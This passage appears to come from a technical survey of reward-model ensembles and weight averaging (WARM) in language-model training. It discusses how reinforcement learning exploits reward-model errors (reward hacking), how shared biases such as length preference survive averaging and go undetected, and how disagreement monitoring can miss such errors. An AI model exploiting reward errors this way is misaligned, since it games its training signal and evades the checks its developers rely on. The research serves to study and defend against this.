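As the correlation between an ensemble's members rises, their mean becomes less reliable, but they also disagree less, which makes the mean look more reliable. In a test with real reward models, averaging four of them reduced the variance only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would have. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of reward models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

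Choosing from more answers can cancel this benefit. If the errors are normally distributed or have similarly thin tails, the mean score overstates the quality of the highest-scoring of K answers by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here v is the variance of the mean score's error. Dividing v by 1.5 lowers this limit by 18%, but raising K from 32 to 181 restores it.

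Afrin and Shihab also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answers came from a small language model, and only 36.7% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Penalising disagreement raised this to 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Five judges overstated quality less than one did, but the test was too small to show much difference between ways of combining their scores.

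### Averaging the weights of reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, which gives one reward model that takes no more compute to run than any other. Unlike SWA, WARM averages weights from separate fine-tuning runs, with different settings and data orders. Averaging weights from two points in a single run worked less well, because early weights were less accurate and late ones were too similar.

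WARM works because all its runs start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights in a connected region of low loss. Weights from separately pretrained models usually can't be averaged this way, so WARM can't use the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

In a summarisation test, a language model trained by reinforcement learning with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. WARM averaged six reward models in this comparison, and the large model that judged the summaries had also supplied the training preferences. Averaging ten reward models delayed the collapse in quality but didn't raise the peak. WARM also beat an ensemble that averaged scores, but that ensemble had only two members, so we can't tell how WARM compares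 with a larger one.

Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer network to explain which features survive weight averaging. If each run learns a given feature with probability p, averaging the scores of many runs scales that feature's contribution by p, while averaging their weights scales it by p². Weight averaging therefore multiplies the contribution of a feature that nine runs in ten learn by 0.81, and that of a feature that two in ten learn by only 0.04. This should suppress quirks of individual runs, such as memorised labelling errors, and in tests with a quarter of the labels reversed, WARM memorised fewer of them.

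A bias that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight. Ramé and colleagues accept that if each reward model relies mainly on length, WARM probably will too, and it produces no disagreement to warn of it. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), WARM and two other kinds of reward model all preferred answers with a particular bias. Under PPO, the bias grew with all three, but much faster with WARM. This fits the theory's prediction for a shared bias, but the three methods differ in too many ways for the result to confirm it.

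### How far the parallel with image attacks goes

Reinforcement learning and an image attack both search for inputs that a fixed model gets wrong. In both cases, averaging an ensemble helps to the extent that its members make different errors. The same factor, (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J, appears in the formulas for the error of the mean score and the squared length of an ensemble's average gradient. Reward models that share their pretraining are less diverse than those that don't, much as SWAG samples around one solution seem to share more weaknesses than separately trained image classifiers.

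An image attack must stay within a fixed distance of a clean image, whereas a language model can move to any answer. The KL penalty discourages unusual answers on average but doesn't forbid any. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 8.4 nats for 12,500 answers, yet the system may return an answer that the original model would have given only once in 12,500 attempts.

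PPO also needs only the reward model's scores, not its gradients, so it resembles a black-box attack with very many queries. The vanishing gradients that made some image classifiers look robust wouldn't stop it.

Training on a reward can cause harm without anyone intending it, but it also improves answers at first. An adversarial change to an image never makes it a better picture of a cat. A rule that rejected every unfamiliar answer would block the improvements from training too. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), which studies meaningless strings as adversarial inputs, reports that ordinary reward hacking mostly stays within meaningful text. The meaningless strings are closer than such hacking to a deliberate attack on an image classifier.

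Developers have one advantage over the defenders of an image classifier: they run the search themselves, so they can stop it early, strengthen the KL penalty or have people read the answers. An exploit in a language model also becomes a habit that shows up across many prompts, such as answering in lists, which is easier to notice than a separate invisible change to each image. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking disagreement among the models that check answers, along with answers that score unusually high but have weak support from independent checks. Only the second measure could catch an error that all the reward models share.
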